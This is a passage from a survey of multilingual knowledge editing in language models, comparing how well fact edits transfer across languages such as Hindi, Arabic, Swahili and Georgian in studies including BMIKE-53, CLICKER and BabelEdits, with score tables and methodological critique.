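Xu and colleagues point out that machine translation can supply parallel text for a task like XNLI, but that parallel facts are much harder to obtain. Removing the 30 rewordings from LU-LAFNs lowered the average score on Bi-ZsRE by less than 0.2 points, so this step does not strictly require a language model that writes good Swahili.

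LU-LAFNs, MEMLA and MEMAT have no published scores in any language from classes 0 to 2. LiME and MPN were tested on Swahili, which is in class 2, as part of XNLI. The only exact figure for Swahili is MPN's rise from 49.82 to 58.04, because LiME's results by language appear only as points on a chart. In XNLI, the model chose among three labels and did not have to write in Swahili.

Cao and colleagues report that amplifying shared neurons improves a model's answers in low-resource languages. This helps the model express facts it has already learned, which is a different problem from adding new ones. LangEdit, a later method, protects directions in the weights instead of searching for neurons, but its six languages are all well resourced.

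## Studies of Indian languages, Arabic and Swahili

The methods covered so far come mostly from research on English, Chinese and the larger European languages. In 2024 and 2025, two teams studied languages of India, two studied Arabic, and one studied eight languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Swahili. The models they edited are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would score. The differences between languages within each study are more informative.

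### True or false in six languages

*Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models* (Beniwal, Nandagopan D and Singh, 2024) reports on model edits made in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali, with each edit tested in all six languages. The task was fact verification, in which the model reads a claim and decides whether it is true or false. For example, if a model accepts the claim that Mumbai is the capital of India, an edit in English should make it reject both that claim and a reworded version in Hindi. With only two possible answers, guessing would score 50%.

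The claims came from FEVER, an English fact-checking dataset, and were translated into the other five languages with Google Translate. Beniwal and colleagues first trained each model to verify facts in one language, then used MEND, a hypernetwork method, to edit its verdicts on 1,193 claims, changing four layers at a time. The table gives their results for XLM-RoBERTa, an older model that covers about 100 languages, after training on Bengali claims and editing the middle layers. Each score is the percentage of reworded claims that received the new verdict.

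| Edit language | English | French | Spanish | Hindi | Gujarati | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.32 | 95.81 | 96.40 | 57.00 | 53.98 | 52.89 |
| French | 93.13 | 96.65 | 93.55 | 54.40 | 52.89 | 52.47 |
| Spanish | 97.48 | 97.48 | 98.41 | 56.33 | 53.90 | 52.64 |
| Hindi | 62.53 | 63.54 | 65.46 | 97.48 | 59.85 | 53.65 |
| Gujarati | 54.82 | 56.33 | 57.25 | 57.92 | 98.49 | 52.89 |
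| Bengali | 54.23 | 55.41 | 55.66 | 56.58 | 58.26 | 97.74 |

English edits nearly always worked in French and Spanish but hardly ever in the three Indian languages. An edit with no effect seems to score about 52 rather than 50. When Beniwal and colleagues edited the first layers instead, English edits changed none of the model's answers to unrelated Bengali claims, yet the score on the edited claims was still 52.05, presumably because the model already gave the required verdict on about half of them. Compared with a score of 52, the English edits in the table had almost no effect in Bengali, very little in Gujarati and a small effect in Hindi.

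But this is one of the hardest settings in the study. When the same model was trained on English claims to verify facts, English edits to the same layers scored 79.55 in Hindi, 63.96 in Gujarati and 66.89 in Bengali. It is unclear why training on Bengali should make English edits less effective in Bengali.

The choice of layers also matters. The next table shows the effect of English edits in three models, all trained on English claims. The BLOOM model is a small version with 560 million parameters.

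| Model | Layers edited | Spanish | Hindi | Gujarati | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | first | 87.85 | 58.93 | 52.56 | 55.24 |
| mBERT | middle | 94.97 | 75.44 | 62.95 | 72.09 |
| mBERT | last | 99.25 | 71.33 | 59.93 | 64.04 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | first | 88.60 | 58.34 | 53.65 | 55.49 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | middle | 97.74 | 79.55 | 63.96 | 66.89 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | last | 96.40 | 71.92 | 60.86 | 63.12 |
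| BLOOM | first | 80.72 | 59.93 | 48.37 | 58.26 |
| BLOOM | middle | 88.77 | 65.55 | 54.99 | 69.32 |
| BLOOM | last | 79.97 | 58.09 | 48.53 | 63.20 |

Beniwal and colleagues conclude that models like mBERT store facts in their last layers and BLOOM in its middle layers, because edits there scored highest on average over all language pairs. For mBERT the margin is less than one point (78.74 against 77.93). The scores also measure only where an edit works, which may not be where the model stores the fact. More usefully, edits to the middle layers scored best for every Indian language in all three models. This may be because languages share more of their internal representation in the middle of the network than near the output.

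Edits transferred much more easily among the Indian languages. In mBERT's middle layers, Hindi edits scored 86.50 in Gujarati and 87.76 in Bengali, well above the scores for English edits. Beniwal and colleagues group the three languages into one "Indic" script family, but each has its own script, so a shared script can't explain this transfer. The close relationship between the languages is a better explanation, and the task also made transfer easier because the model only had to give a verdict, not write any names. Other kinds of edit may not transfer this well. In 2026, Verma and colleagues found that ROME edits in Hindi had little effect in Urdu.

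Poor translation probably lowered the Gujarati scores a little. Two native speakers per language checked 150 translations, and on average they accepted 63% of the Gujarati ones as fully correct, compared with 76% for Hindi and 91% for French. But edits made in Hindi did well on Gujarati claims from the same translated set, so poor translation is unlikely to be the main reason edits made in English did badly on them.

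Edits in the Indian languages also changed more answers to unrelated claims than English edits did. Gujarati edits to mBERT's last layers left only 69.32% of answers to unrelated Gujarati claims unchanged, compared with 99.18% for English edits and English claims. Editing the middle layers instead left 83.97% of the Gujarati answers unchanged.

### Models built for Hindi, Tamil and Kannada

*Breaking Boundaries* used a harder test, in which the model had to write the new answer itself. The study used Google Translate to translate about 550 items each from CounterFact and zsRE into German, French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. For the European languages, it edited two general models, Mistral-7B and TowerInstruct-7B. For the Indian languages, it edited three models that other developers had each adapted to one language: OpenHathi for Hindi, Tamil-LLaMA for Tamil and Kan-LLaMA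 for Kannada.

The table gives reliability on CounterFact, as the percentage of replies that contained the new answer.

| Test language | Model | ROME, edit in the same language | ROME, English edit | MEMIT, edit in the same language | MEMIT, English edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Mistral | 83 | 50 | 73 | 54 |
| Spanish | Mistral | 81 | 57 | 78 | 56 |
| French | Mistral | 83 | 49 | 79 | 51 |
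| Italian | Mistral | 86 | 47 | 80 | 44 |
| Hindi | OpenHathi | 2 | 56 | 45 | 2 |
| Tamil | Tamil-LLaMA | 12 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| Kannada | Kan-LLaMA | 21 | 1 | 14 | 0 |

About half of the English edits worked in the European languages, but hardly any worked in Tamil or Kannada. The two groups were tested on different models, so the gap may not be due to language alone. The Tamil results with MEMIT are better evidence because they come from a single model, Tamil-LLaMA, which gave the new answer in Tamil 48% of the time after a Tamil edit and 1% of the time after an English one.

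The two ROME scores for Hindi appear to have been swapped. As printed, Hindi edits almost never work in Hindi, while English edits work in Hindi 56% of the time. MEMIT shows the opposite pattern on the same model, and on zsRE, English edits with ROME score only 3% in Hindi. If the scores were swapped, English edits failed in all three Indian languages with both methods. *Breaking Boundaries* accepts the 56% as printed and describes it as quite good.

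The researchers also tried merging the three Indian-language models into one, by combining the changes that set each of them apart from its base model. The merged model accepted English edits well, with 95% reliability in English for MEMIT, but scored 1% or less in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada after those edits. These low scores don't show whether English edits can transfer to the Indian languages, because the model also failed when it was edited and tested in the same Indian language, scoring 7% in Hindi, 1% in Tamil and 0% in Kannada with MEMIT. Merging seems to have damaged the abilities it was meant to combine.

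Translating the portability questions introduced errors. For example, when a question about which language family the official language of Sastamala, a Finnish town, belongs to was translated into French and back, "language family" became "family language". The researchers therefore had GPT-4 turn each question into a sentence to complete before translating it. Portability still never exceeded 8% in the four European languages, so the near-zero values in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada are not evidence of a problem specific to those languages.

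### Edits in Swahili, questions in English

In *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing*, Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied transfer in the opposite direction, from other languages into English. Their test set, CroLin-MQuAKE, takes 3,000 items with invented facts and 1,868 with real changes from MQuAKE, whose questions take two to four steps to answer. They translated the edits into German, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili with Google Translate, but kept the questions in English. The Swahili scores therefore measure whether a model can use a fact given in Swahili to answer in English, not how well it answers questions asked in Swahili.

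The human checking was less extensive than Durrani and colleagues suggest in their table of test sets. Experts checked 50 edits each in German, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali, and found almost no errors. For Spanish, Russian and Swahili, Khandelwal and colleagues instead translated 50 edits back into English and measured the overlap with the original. That measure is unreliable here, since Chinese had by far the lowest overlap (a BLEU score of 23.0) although an expert judged that every Chinese translation kept its meaning.

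The editing method CLEVER-CKE doesn't change the model's weights, but looks up new facts as they become relevant. For example, an edit in Swahili might change Rainn Wilson's nationality to Croatian, and someone might then ask in English who the head of state of his country is.

1. Store the edit outside the model as a sentence: "Rainn Wilson ni raia wa Kroatia."
2. Have the language model split the question into steps. The first is "What is the country of citizenship of Rainn Wilson?"
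3. Turn this step and every stored edit into vectors, using a small multilingual model called a retriever, and pick the edit with the highest cosine similarity to the step.
4. If the similarity reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7, give the edit to the language model, which reads off the answer and puts it into English: Croatia. Otherwise, let the language model answer from its own knowledge.
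5. Use the answer in the next step, "What is the name of the current head of state in Croatia?", and repeat.

Most of the work went into training the retriever. Older retrievers often matched words instead of meaning. One of them, asked for the head of state of the USA, returned an edit about the head of state of Mongolia. To discourage this, Khandelwal and colleagues used the penalty

L = max( d(a, b) − d(a, n) + α, 0 )

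where d is the distance between two vectors. Here a is an edit in one language, b is the same edit in another language, and n is a copy of a with a different subject, object or both. The penalty disappears once n is further from a than b is, by a margin of at least α. This pulls translations together and pushes apart sentences that share most of their words but state different facts. A second penalty has the same form, with an English question as a, the edit that answers it as b, and a random edit as n. The retriever also learns from a standard loss that separates matching pairs of questions and edits from mismatched ones.

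On 50 validation questions, adding the two penalties to the standard loss raised accuracy from 26% to 76% for English edits and from 20% to 58% for Swahili edits. For Hindi edits, accuracy fell from 16% to 12%, a difference of two questions.

The table shows how often ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave the right final answer with CLEVER-CKE, when all the edits were in the store. The first two columns of scores use one retriever trained on all eight languages. For the last column, each language had its own retriever, trained only on English and that language.

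| Edit language | Invented facts | Real changes | Real changes, two-language retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.1 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| German | 24.3 | 59.3 | 63.6 |
| Swahili | 22.0 | 51.8 | 47.7 |
| Spanish | 19.1 | 28.7 | 45.7 |
| Russian | 15.2 | 31.4 | 58.0 |
| Chinese | 12.3 | 35.7 | 46.6 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 14.3 | 20.7 |
| Hindi | 10.5 | 17.0 | 39.3 |

Swahili edits worked better than edits in Russian, Chinese or Hindi, which have far more digital text. Khandelwal and colleagues found the same pattern with an earlier retrieval method and attributed it to the Latin script, which models split into fewer pieces and represent better. Shared spelling may be another, simpler reason. "Rainn Wilson" is spelled the same in the Swahili edit and the English question, so the retriever can match the name even if it handles Swahili poorly. In Hindi or Russian, it has to match the name across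 scripts.

Part of the gap was due to retrieval, because the two-language retrievers raised Russian by almost 27 points and Hindi by 22 with the same language model and edits. In a sample of 30 questions per language, retrieval errors contributed to about 43% of the answers for Hindi edits and 8% for English ones. Bengali stayed low even with its own retriever. The Spanish result is probably specific to ChatGPT, because Spanish edits scored 51.6 on real changes with LLaMA-2.

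CLEVER-CKE's overall advantage is less certain than the paper's reported gain of "up to 30%", which holds against one of the two earlier methods, PokeMQA. The other method, MeLLo, averaged 39.0 on real changes with ChatGPT once it had a multilingual retriever. CLEVER-CKE scored 42.6 in the paper's main results, but its scores for individual languages average only 38.1. With LLaMA-2, CLEVER-CKE clearly leads MeLLo, 40.6 to 26.5.

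Khandelwal and colleagues also edited LLaMA-2's weights with ROME and MEMIT. Accuracy with both methods averaged below 5% across the eight languages, even with only 100 edits. They did not publish separate scores for each language, and both methods also do badly on multi-step questions in English, so these results do not show how much of the failure comes from language.

Khandelwal and colleagues describe their languages as "medium to high" resource and leave low-resource languages to future work because translation into them is less accurate. But elsewhere in the paper they call Swahili low-resource, which fits better because Swahili is in class 2.

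### Arabic test sets and local facts

Arabic has plenty of digital text, but its script and grammar differ greatly from those of English. *MQA-KEAL* (Ali, Daftardar and colleagues, 2024) studied multi-step questions, with both the edits and the questions in Arabic. It therefore shows how well editing works within Arabic but does not measure transfer between languages.

They made two test sets. MQuAKE-AR is a translation of MQuAKE. Language models such as ChatGPT translated the items and scored the translations, and people then corrected the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. MQA-AEval is new and contains 229 questions, mostly about recent events in the Arabian Peninsula. All but 20 need two steps.

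Like CLEVER-CKE, the MQA-KEAL method splits a question into steps and looks for a relevant edit at each one. Instead of storing edits as sentences, it stores them as triples of subject, relation and object. Ali and colleagues explain why with the question "What is the hometown of the author of *Reading Lolita in Tehran*?" A search through whole sentences might return the edit "The hometown of Lolita is Tehran", which shares many words with the question but is irrelevant. With triples, the method can first look for the book's author and then for that person's hometown.

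At each step the method retrieves the ten most similar edits and filters them with logical rules. Under some rules, one relation implies another, so an edit about someone's father can answer a question about a parent. Other rules chain relations, so if a person lives in a city and the city is on a continent, the person lives on that continent. When no rule applies, the method uses the most similar edit if it is similar enough, and otherwise queries the language model.

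The next table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with all the edits in place. Jais is a 13-billion-parameter model built for Arabic and English.

| Model | Method | MQuAKE-AR, invented facts | MQuAKE-AR, real changes | MQA-AEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | ROME | 2.45 | 1.45 | 3.95 |
| Jais | MEMIT | 1.97 | 11.87 | 4.54 |
| Jais | MeLLo | 12.55 | 27.27 | 22.65 |
| Jais | MQA-KEAL | 18.17 | 42.89 | 34.38 |
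| GPT-3.5 | MeLLo | 15.07 | 45.41 | 32.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | MQA-KEAL | 22.50 | 65.45 | 41.65 |

The rules account for about half of MQA-KEAL's lead over MeLLo. Without them, MQA-KEAL's score with GPT-3.5 on real changes falls from 65.45 to 55.01.

Weight edits fail on multi-step questions in Arabic much as they do in English. Even when Ali and colleagues edited one item at a time, Jais with ROME correctly answered only 5.79% of the questions about invented facts. In English, GPT-J with ROME correctly answered 7.4% on the original MQuAKE. The number of steps therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the language.

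The difference between the last two columns bears on the objection that translated test sets leave out local knowledge. Both sets concern real events and mostly need two steps, and the local set should be easier because it has far fewer edits to search through. Yet MQA-KEAL with GPT-3.5 scores almost 24 points lower on the local set, so its good score on translated questions did not carry over to questions about the places where people speak the language. Ali and colleagues suggest three reasons: models have read little about the region, many of the events happened after their training, and alternative spellings of Arabic names are hard to collect. Their error analysis gives only weak support to the first two. Of 50 wrong answers by AceGPT, an Arabic version of Llama 2, they blamed about 11% on the model's replies and 25% on retrieval, but they put almost half in a miscellaneous category.

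In *An Exploration of Knowledge Editing for Arabic*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2025) studied how edits transfer between Arabic and English. They call their paper the first study of Arabic editing, although MQA-KEAL appeared ten months earlier. They translated zsRE and CounterFact into Arabic and compared ROME, MEMIT, in-context editing and LTE on Llama-2-7B-chat. ROME and MEMIT had trouble transferring edits across languages, while methods that rely on instruction tuning, such as LTE, did better. The survey's finding that English edits transfer better than Arabic ones comes from this study.

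Llama 2's training text was overwhelmingly English, so its weak Arabic may explain some of that imbalance. Repeating the comparison on a model such as Jais would help separate the two explanations. Mousi and colleagues also extended LTE to train on more than one language, and released the training data and the Arabic test sets.

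## Editing through the prompt in 53 languages

The studies of Hindi, Arabic and Swahili covered eight languages at most. LiME covered 53, but its test accepted a name in the language of the edit even when the question was in another language. In *BMIKE-53*, Nie, Shao and colleagues (2024) required the answer to be in the language of the question. They put each new fact into the prompt in English, then questioned the model in 52 other languages, including Georgian, Welsh, Tamil and Cebuano.

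### Three English test sets in translation

BMIKE-53 combines 743 items from zsRE, 1,031 from CounterFact and 784 from WikiFactDiff, a set of facts that recently changed in the real world. Each item has questions for all four measures. GPT-4o translated everything from English. Nie and colleagues also tried Google Translate and a dedicated translation model, but found GPT-4o more accurate and better at preserving the file format.

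The quality checks covered few of the languages. Native speakers of some languages, which the paper does not name, reviewed a sample of sentences. The team also translated sentences back into English, but published the results only for Spanish, Vietnamese, Russian, Chinese and German, where BLEU scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. All five languages have plenty of digital text, so these scores are weak evidence of the quality of the Georgian or Tamil questions. Even the German has errors. In one of the paper's own examples, the answer to a question about an architect's art movement is "Wirbel", which means a whirl or vortex. The correct answer is "Vortizismus" (vorticism), so a model that gave it would be marked wrong.

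### Four kinds of prompt

Suppose the new fact is that Darrell Spencer was born in 1944. The prompt gives this fact in English ("When was Darrell Spencer born? 1944"), followed by a German question, "Bei welchem historischen Ereignis wurde Darrell Spencer geboren?" ("During which historical event was Darrell Spencer born?"). The correct answer is "Zweiter Weltkrieg", the Second World War. The question tests portability because its answer follows from the new fact, although the paper's diagram labels it a locality question.

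The prompt can also begin with worked examples, each with another English fact, a German question and its German answer. In one example, the fact gives tuberculosis as the cause of Earl Hooker's death, and the answer to the German question about it is "Tuberkulose". Nie and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt: no examples, one example chosen at random, eight examples covering all four types of question, and eight examples of the same type as the test question. The table shows average F1 over the 52 languages for Llama 3.1 8B.

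| Examples in the prompt | zsRE, reliability | zsRE, locality | zsRE, portability | CounterFact, locality | CounterFact, portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 18.7 | 11.2 |
| One | 75.3 | 13.4 | 20.8 | 12.7 | 21.9 |
| Eight, mixed types | 74.3 | 15.5 | 25.2 | 11.4 | 23.7 |
| Eight, matching type | 74.9 | 16.2 | 32.9 | 47.6 | 41.2 |

A single example gives the full gain in reliability, but portability keeps rising with more and better-matched examples. On the real changes in WikiFactDiff, portability reaches only 14.6 even with matching examples.

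Locality on zsRE is low, at 27.0 even in English, but the scores are hard to interpret because the paper compares replies with reference answers and gives no score for the unedited model.

The bigger problem is that nobody could use matching examples in practice, because choosing them requires knowing in advance whether the next question concerns the edited fact. Eight locality examples all show the model ignoring the new fact, which reveals that the next question is unrelated to it. Mixed examples don't require this knowledge, but with them locality on CounterFact was lower than with no examples.

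Nie and colleagues also tested four methods that change a model's weights, using CounterFact in ten languages. Fine-tuning with LoRA was the most reliable, with an average F1 of 45, while ROME averaged 33. In the same languages, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64 with the fact in the prompt and no examples. The comparison is rough because Nie and colleagues do not say which model's weights they changed.

### Script and language family

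F1 is unreliable for comparing these languages. With no examples, Georgian has the highest portability F1 of all 52 languages (25.4) but the lowest exact match (0.7). F1 probably counts units smaller than words here, so a wrong Georgian answer can still share many of them with the right one. The rest of this comparison therefore uses exact match.

With eight matching examples, reliability on zsRE was 98.8 in English. Among the other languages, it was highest in German (80.4), Malay (79.3), Cebuano (78.9) and Indonesian (78.7), and lowest in Georgian (24.7), Bengali (25.4), Armenian (25.6) and Tamil (26.7). Malay, Cebuano and Indonesian use the Latin alphabet though they are unrelated to English, while Bengali and Armenian are Indo-European like English but have their own scripts.

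The same pattern holds across the whole set. The next table averages the paper's reliability scores for each language. Each score is a percentage of the English score.

| Group | Languages | zsRE | WikiFactDiff | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin script, Indo-European | 23 | 73 | 80 | 65 |
| Latin script, other families | 10 | 75 | 82 | 63 |
| Other scripts, Indo-European | 11 | 48 | 26 | 65 |
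| Other scripts, other families | 8 | 49 | 24 | 72 |

On zsRE and WikiFactDiff, language family makes almost no difference once script is held constant. On WikiFactDiff, the weakest Latin-script language, Latvian, reaches 62% of the English score, while the strongest language in any other script, Serbian, reaches 59%. Nie and colleagues found that scores correlated positively with similarity to English in grammar and sound and with geographic closeness, but not with family relationship.

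Serbian and Croatian allow a closer comparison because they are nearly the same language. Croatian uses the Latin alphabet, while Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic, and the paper counts it as non-Latin. On zsRE, Croatian reaches 75% of the English score and Serbian 56%. On WikiFactDiff, Croatian reaches 79% and Serbian 59%.

The paper describes the effect of script as consistent across the three datasets, but reliability on CounterFact is an exception. Japanese does best there, at 92% of the English score, while the worst languages are Latvian (31%), Lithuanian (33%), Estonian (35%) and Finnish (37%), which all use the Latin alphabet. Serbian also scores higher than Croatian (64% against 50%). Nie and colleagues found no correlation between these scores and any property of the languages. They suggest that all languages did uniformly well, but the scores range from 31% to 92%.

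A likelier explanation is that the two datasets have different kinds of answers. CounterFact answers are single words, often common ones such as "Europe", and a model that can write Japanese can produce the Japanese word for Europe. WikiFactDiff answers average two and a half words and include names such as Team Ukyo. As with ReMaKE, the model can often copy such names in Latin-script languages, but in Georgian it has to match GPT-4o's spelling exactly.

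The low Baltic, Estonian and Finnish scores may be partly due to exact match penalising differences in grammatical endings. On CounterFact with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, Finnish scores 53.1 by F1 and 36.0 by exact match, a much wider gap than in German (88.1 and 85.0). Hungarian also has many case endings, yet it reaches 76% of the English score on Llama 3.1 8B.

### The right answer in the wrong language

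Nie and colleagues attribute much of the effect of script to language confusion. In one example, the new fact makes Philadelphia the home town of the musician Spike Hughes, and the model is asked in Chinese which famous food people associate with his city. The model used the new fact correctly and answered "Cheesesteak", but it scored zero because the expected answer was 奶酪牛排. In Spanish or Malay, an answer in English often goes unnoticed because the name is the same in both languages.

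The paper gives examples of language confusion but doesn't count them, so its scores offer only indirect evidence of how common the problem is. On zsRE, adding eight matching examples to the prompt raised exact-match reliability from 37.7 to 69.9 in Japanese and from 35.3 to 60.0 in Chinese. The prompt contained the new fact with or without the examples, so much of the original shortfall must have come from the form of the answers. In Georgian, the same examples raised the score only from 20.5 to 24.7.

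Language confusion can't be the main problem in Georgian, or at least not the only one. With matching examples, Georgian scores 24.7 by exact match and 59.7 by F1. The 75.3% of answers that are not exact must therefore have an average F1 of about 46:

(59.7 − 24.7) / (100 − 24.7) ≈ 0.46

An answer in English shares no letters with a Georgian one and would normally add nothing to F1, so at least about half of the inexact answers must be at least partly in Georgian. Some of these may be misspelt names and others wrong answers. The same calculation for Chinese gives 0.36, so up to about two-thirds of the failures could be answers in English.

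### CLICKER: deciding when to use the fact

*CLICKER* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both weaknesses of prompt-based editing: the new fact affects unrelated questions, and the answer can come out in the wrong language. For example, the store of edits might include the false claim that the official language of the United Nations is Indonesian, and a user might ask about it in Chinese.

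1. Search the store for the fact closest in meaning to the question. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold (0.60 for English and Chinese), or the closest match is a special "no relevant edit" entry, pass the question to the model unchanged.
2. Otherwise, put the fact in front of the question, along with 16 worked examples in English and Chinese. Some repeat the wording of the new fact and others rephrase it.
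3. Ask the model to put its answer into the language of the question, here 印尼语 (Indonesian).

The first step uses a multilingual text encoder, which Jiang and colleagues trained on sets of a question, an edited fact and a "no relevant edit" entry. A question about the edited fact should be closer to that fact than to the "no relevant edit" entry. A similar but unrelated question, such as one about the official language of South Africa, should be closer to the "no relevant edit" entry.

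To test this, they built Multi-CounterFact, a translation of CounterFact into German, French, Japanese and Chinese made with GPT-4o-mini. It has ten unrelated questions per edit, all about the same kind of fact as the edit, while earlier multilingual sets based on zsRE have only one. Two of the researchers checked 250 records each in Chinese and Japanese, their native languages, and found that about 1% needed correction.

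The table shows exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after English edits, compared with ReMaKE, the earlier retrieval method.

| Test language | ReMaKE, reliability | CLICKER, reliability | ReMaKE, locality | CLICKER, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 89.00 | 86.00 | 12.50 | 100.00 |
| French | 75.50 | 81.50 | 9.75 | 99.90 |
| Japanese | 78.00 | 77.50 | 10.85 | 99.60 |
| Chinese | 85.50 | 93.00 | 17.90 | 98.00 |

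The two methods are about equally reliable on Qwen, but CLICKER almost never changes the answer to an unrelated question. On GPT-4o-mini it is also more reliable, averaging 94.5 against 84.6. Its advantage in locality comes from the first step. When Jiang and colleagues gave CLICKER the ReMaKE retriever, locality on Chinese questions fell from 98.00 to 15.25, and when they added a fact and examples to every question, it fell to 0.10. With 900 facts in the store, CLICKER's own retriever still correctly rejected 92% of unrelated questions, while ReMaKE's rejected 40%.

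The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ReMaKE. ReMaKE had high locality in its original tests on MzsRE, but averaged only 21 on Qwen and 47 on GPT-4o-mini when Jiang and colleagues ran it on the same test set. Their version adds worked examples to every prompt, even when no stored fact is relevant, which probably explains much of the drop. On MzsRE with Qwen, ReMaKE was slightly more reliable than CLICKER after English edits (63.3 against 61.6).

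CLICKER also provides the most direct measure of language confusion. Without the third step, reliability fell from 93.0 to 91.5 for English edits with Chinese questions, and from 82.5 to 77.5 for Chinese edits with English questions. A Chinese fact in the prompt can therefore lead to a Chinese answer, so confusion isn't always a drift towards English. These losses are small, but Qwen writes Chinese well and the worked examples already show which language to use. A model with weak Georgian could gain more from a reminder, or could fail to produce the Georgian word even with one.

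The results support the idea that the script gap depends on the type of answer. GPT-4o-mini with ReMaKE scored 96.0 in Chinese and 91.0 in German on the single-word answers of Multi-CounterFact, but 52.4 in Chinese and 80.4 in German on MzsRE. Jiang and colleagues left out low-resource languages because translation into them is still too unreliable.

### Does script or relatedness matter more?

Durrani and colleagues consider language relatedness the best predictor of transfer, and Wei and colleagues also found that edits transfer better within a language family. Both conclusions rest largely on methods that change the model's weights. In BMIKE-53, the prompt contains the new fact and the model only has to interpret the question and write the answer, so it makes sense that spelling matters more than relatedness. ReMaKE and ROME differed in the same way on MzsRE.

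For weight edits, it is harder to say which factor matters more. Ifergan and colleagues tested whether a change made in one language also appeared in another, which would suggest that the two share the model's representation of that fact. They found more sharing between languages with the same script, but also that a model can answer consistently in two languages without sharing the fact between them, especially when the scripts differ. These findings go against the view that a common script adds only a marginal benefit. Results from Indian languages are mixed. Hindi edits with ROME had little effect in Urdu, but Hindi edits transferred well to Gujarati and Bengali in true-or-false tests.

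A model's training can matter as much as language family or script. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, edited BLOOM-3b in English to change Steve Jobs's employer from Apple to Microsoft, then measured how the model divided its probability between the two companies in other languages. Microsoft's share rose from 0.07 to 0.66 in Spanish and from 0.09 to 0.60 in Vietnamese, but only from 0.18 to 0.25 in Hungarian and from 0.01 to 0.03 in Greek. Neither family nor script predicts this order, since Vietnamese is unrelated to English and Hungarian uses the Latin alphabet. BLOOM's training text included Spanish and Vietnamese but not Hungarian or Greek. Before the edit, the model's rankings of possible answers also matched its English rankings much more closely in Spanish and Vietnamese than in Hungarian and Greek.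 A second edit, which changed Elon Musk's employer from Tesla to Chanel, also took effect more strongly in Spanish and Vietnamese than in Hungarian, though two edits to one small model can only illustrate the pattern.

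## A benchmark of 60 languages and the 11 that were tested

In *BabelEdits*, Green, Gaschi and colleagues (2025) released a public test set of 13,366 facts in 60 languages, seven more than BMIKE-53. They tried to fix the bad translation of names in earlier sets and proposed an editing method that recognises the edited subject by its name in any language. Because of the computing required, they tested edited models in only 11 of the 60 languages.

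### Choosing the 60 languages

Green and colleagues started with the 50 languages of *XTREME-R* (2021), Ruder and colleagues' collection of tests for multilingual models, because it covers many scripts and language families. They removed Wolof, a West African language, because Google Translate did not support it. They then added 11 languages that Google Translate supported and whose Wikipedias had more than 500,000 articles. They don't explain this threshold, but it suits their method, which draws subjects from popular Wikipedia pages.

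*110 new languages are coming to Google Translate* (Caswell, 2024) lists Wolof among the languages added to Google's public translator in June 2024, a year before Green and colleagues' paper appeared. But they used the version for programmers, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation release notes* mention no addition of Wolof up to May 2025, so their reason for dropping the language seems to have still applied. The notes do list Quechua, from September 2022.

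The 11 additions appear to be Armenian, Belarusian, Catalan, Croatian, Czech, Danish, Norwegian, Serbian, Slovak, Swedish and Uzbek. Nine are European. Ruder and colleagues had already acknowledged that *XTREME-R* had few languages of Africa and the Americas because labelled data was lacking, and these changes made the imbalance slightly worse. Besides Arabic, the African languages in BabelEdits are Afrikaans, Swahili and Yoruba. Quechua and Haitian Creole represent the Americas.

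BabelEdits includes nine languages in class 1, five in class 2 and none in class 0 under Joshi and colleagues' classification. One of the nine is Norwegian, which has plenty of text, including 1.5 million Wikipedia articles.

The choice of languages also limited the choice of facts. Green and colleagues took the most viewed pages of each Wikipedia and kept only subjects with a name in all 60 languages, so a subject known mainly to Quechua speakers would rarely be included. They looked up the names in BabelNet, which groups a thing's names in many languages into one entry and links related entries. In the test set, 26% of the subjects belong to media and the press and 16% to sport and games, but only 0.12% to farming, fishing and hunting. Like other translated test sets, BabelEdits leaves out most local knowledge.

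To make the edits, the team picked 132 relations from BabelNet, such as where something is located, and had GPT-4o write a question for each. The new answer comes from another subject with the same relation, so one country might replace another. The experiments use 1,042 facts that the researchers set aside for testing.

### Turkey the country and turkey the bird

Earlier test sets often used separate translations of the question, the subject and the answer. A translator given only the word "Turkey" cannot tell which meaning is right. Green and colleagues collected errors of this kind from Google Translate.

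| English | Translation | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Truthahn (German, the bird) | Türkei |
| Mortal Kombat | Combattimento Mortale (Italian) | Mortal Kombat |
| Mountain Dew | Whisky (French) | Mountain Dew |
| 2006 | 2549 (Thai) | 2006 |

The 2549 in the last example is the year 2006 in the Thai Buddhist calendar. A Thai reader might accept it, but a scorer that checks for "2006" would reject it.

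Errors like these affect both the test questions and the expected answers. If the German question asks about a bird, the new fact about the country that was edited into the model is irrelevant. If the expected answer is a bird, the model is marked wrong for naming the country.

Green and colleagues instead translated the question and its new answer together, with markers around the subject and the answer. For example, they marked "Leonardo DiCaprio" in a question about which language the actor speaks, and "Japanese" in the new answer that followed. The names were translated in context, and the markers showed where each one ended up. The team could then replace the subject's name with alternatives from BabelNet to test whether an edit also works for those names. A second translation model, NLLB, corrected any grammar broken by the swap.

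Native speakers of six languages compared the result with separate translation, without knowing which version was which. They saw only questions where the two versions differed.

| Language | Preferred the marked version | Questions compared |
|---|---|---|
| French | 90.0% | 100 |
| Italian | 89.0% | 100 |
| German | 81.9% | 83 |
| Spanish | 76.0% | 100 |
| Croatian | 59.2% | 71 |
| Russian | 56.0% | 100 |

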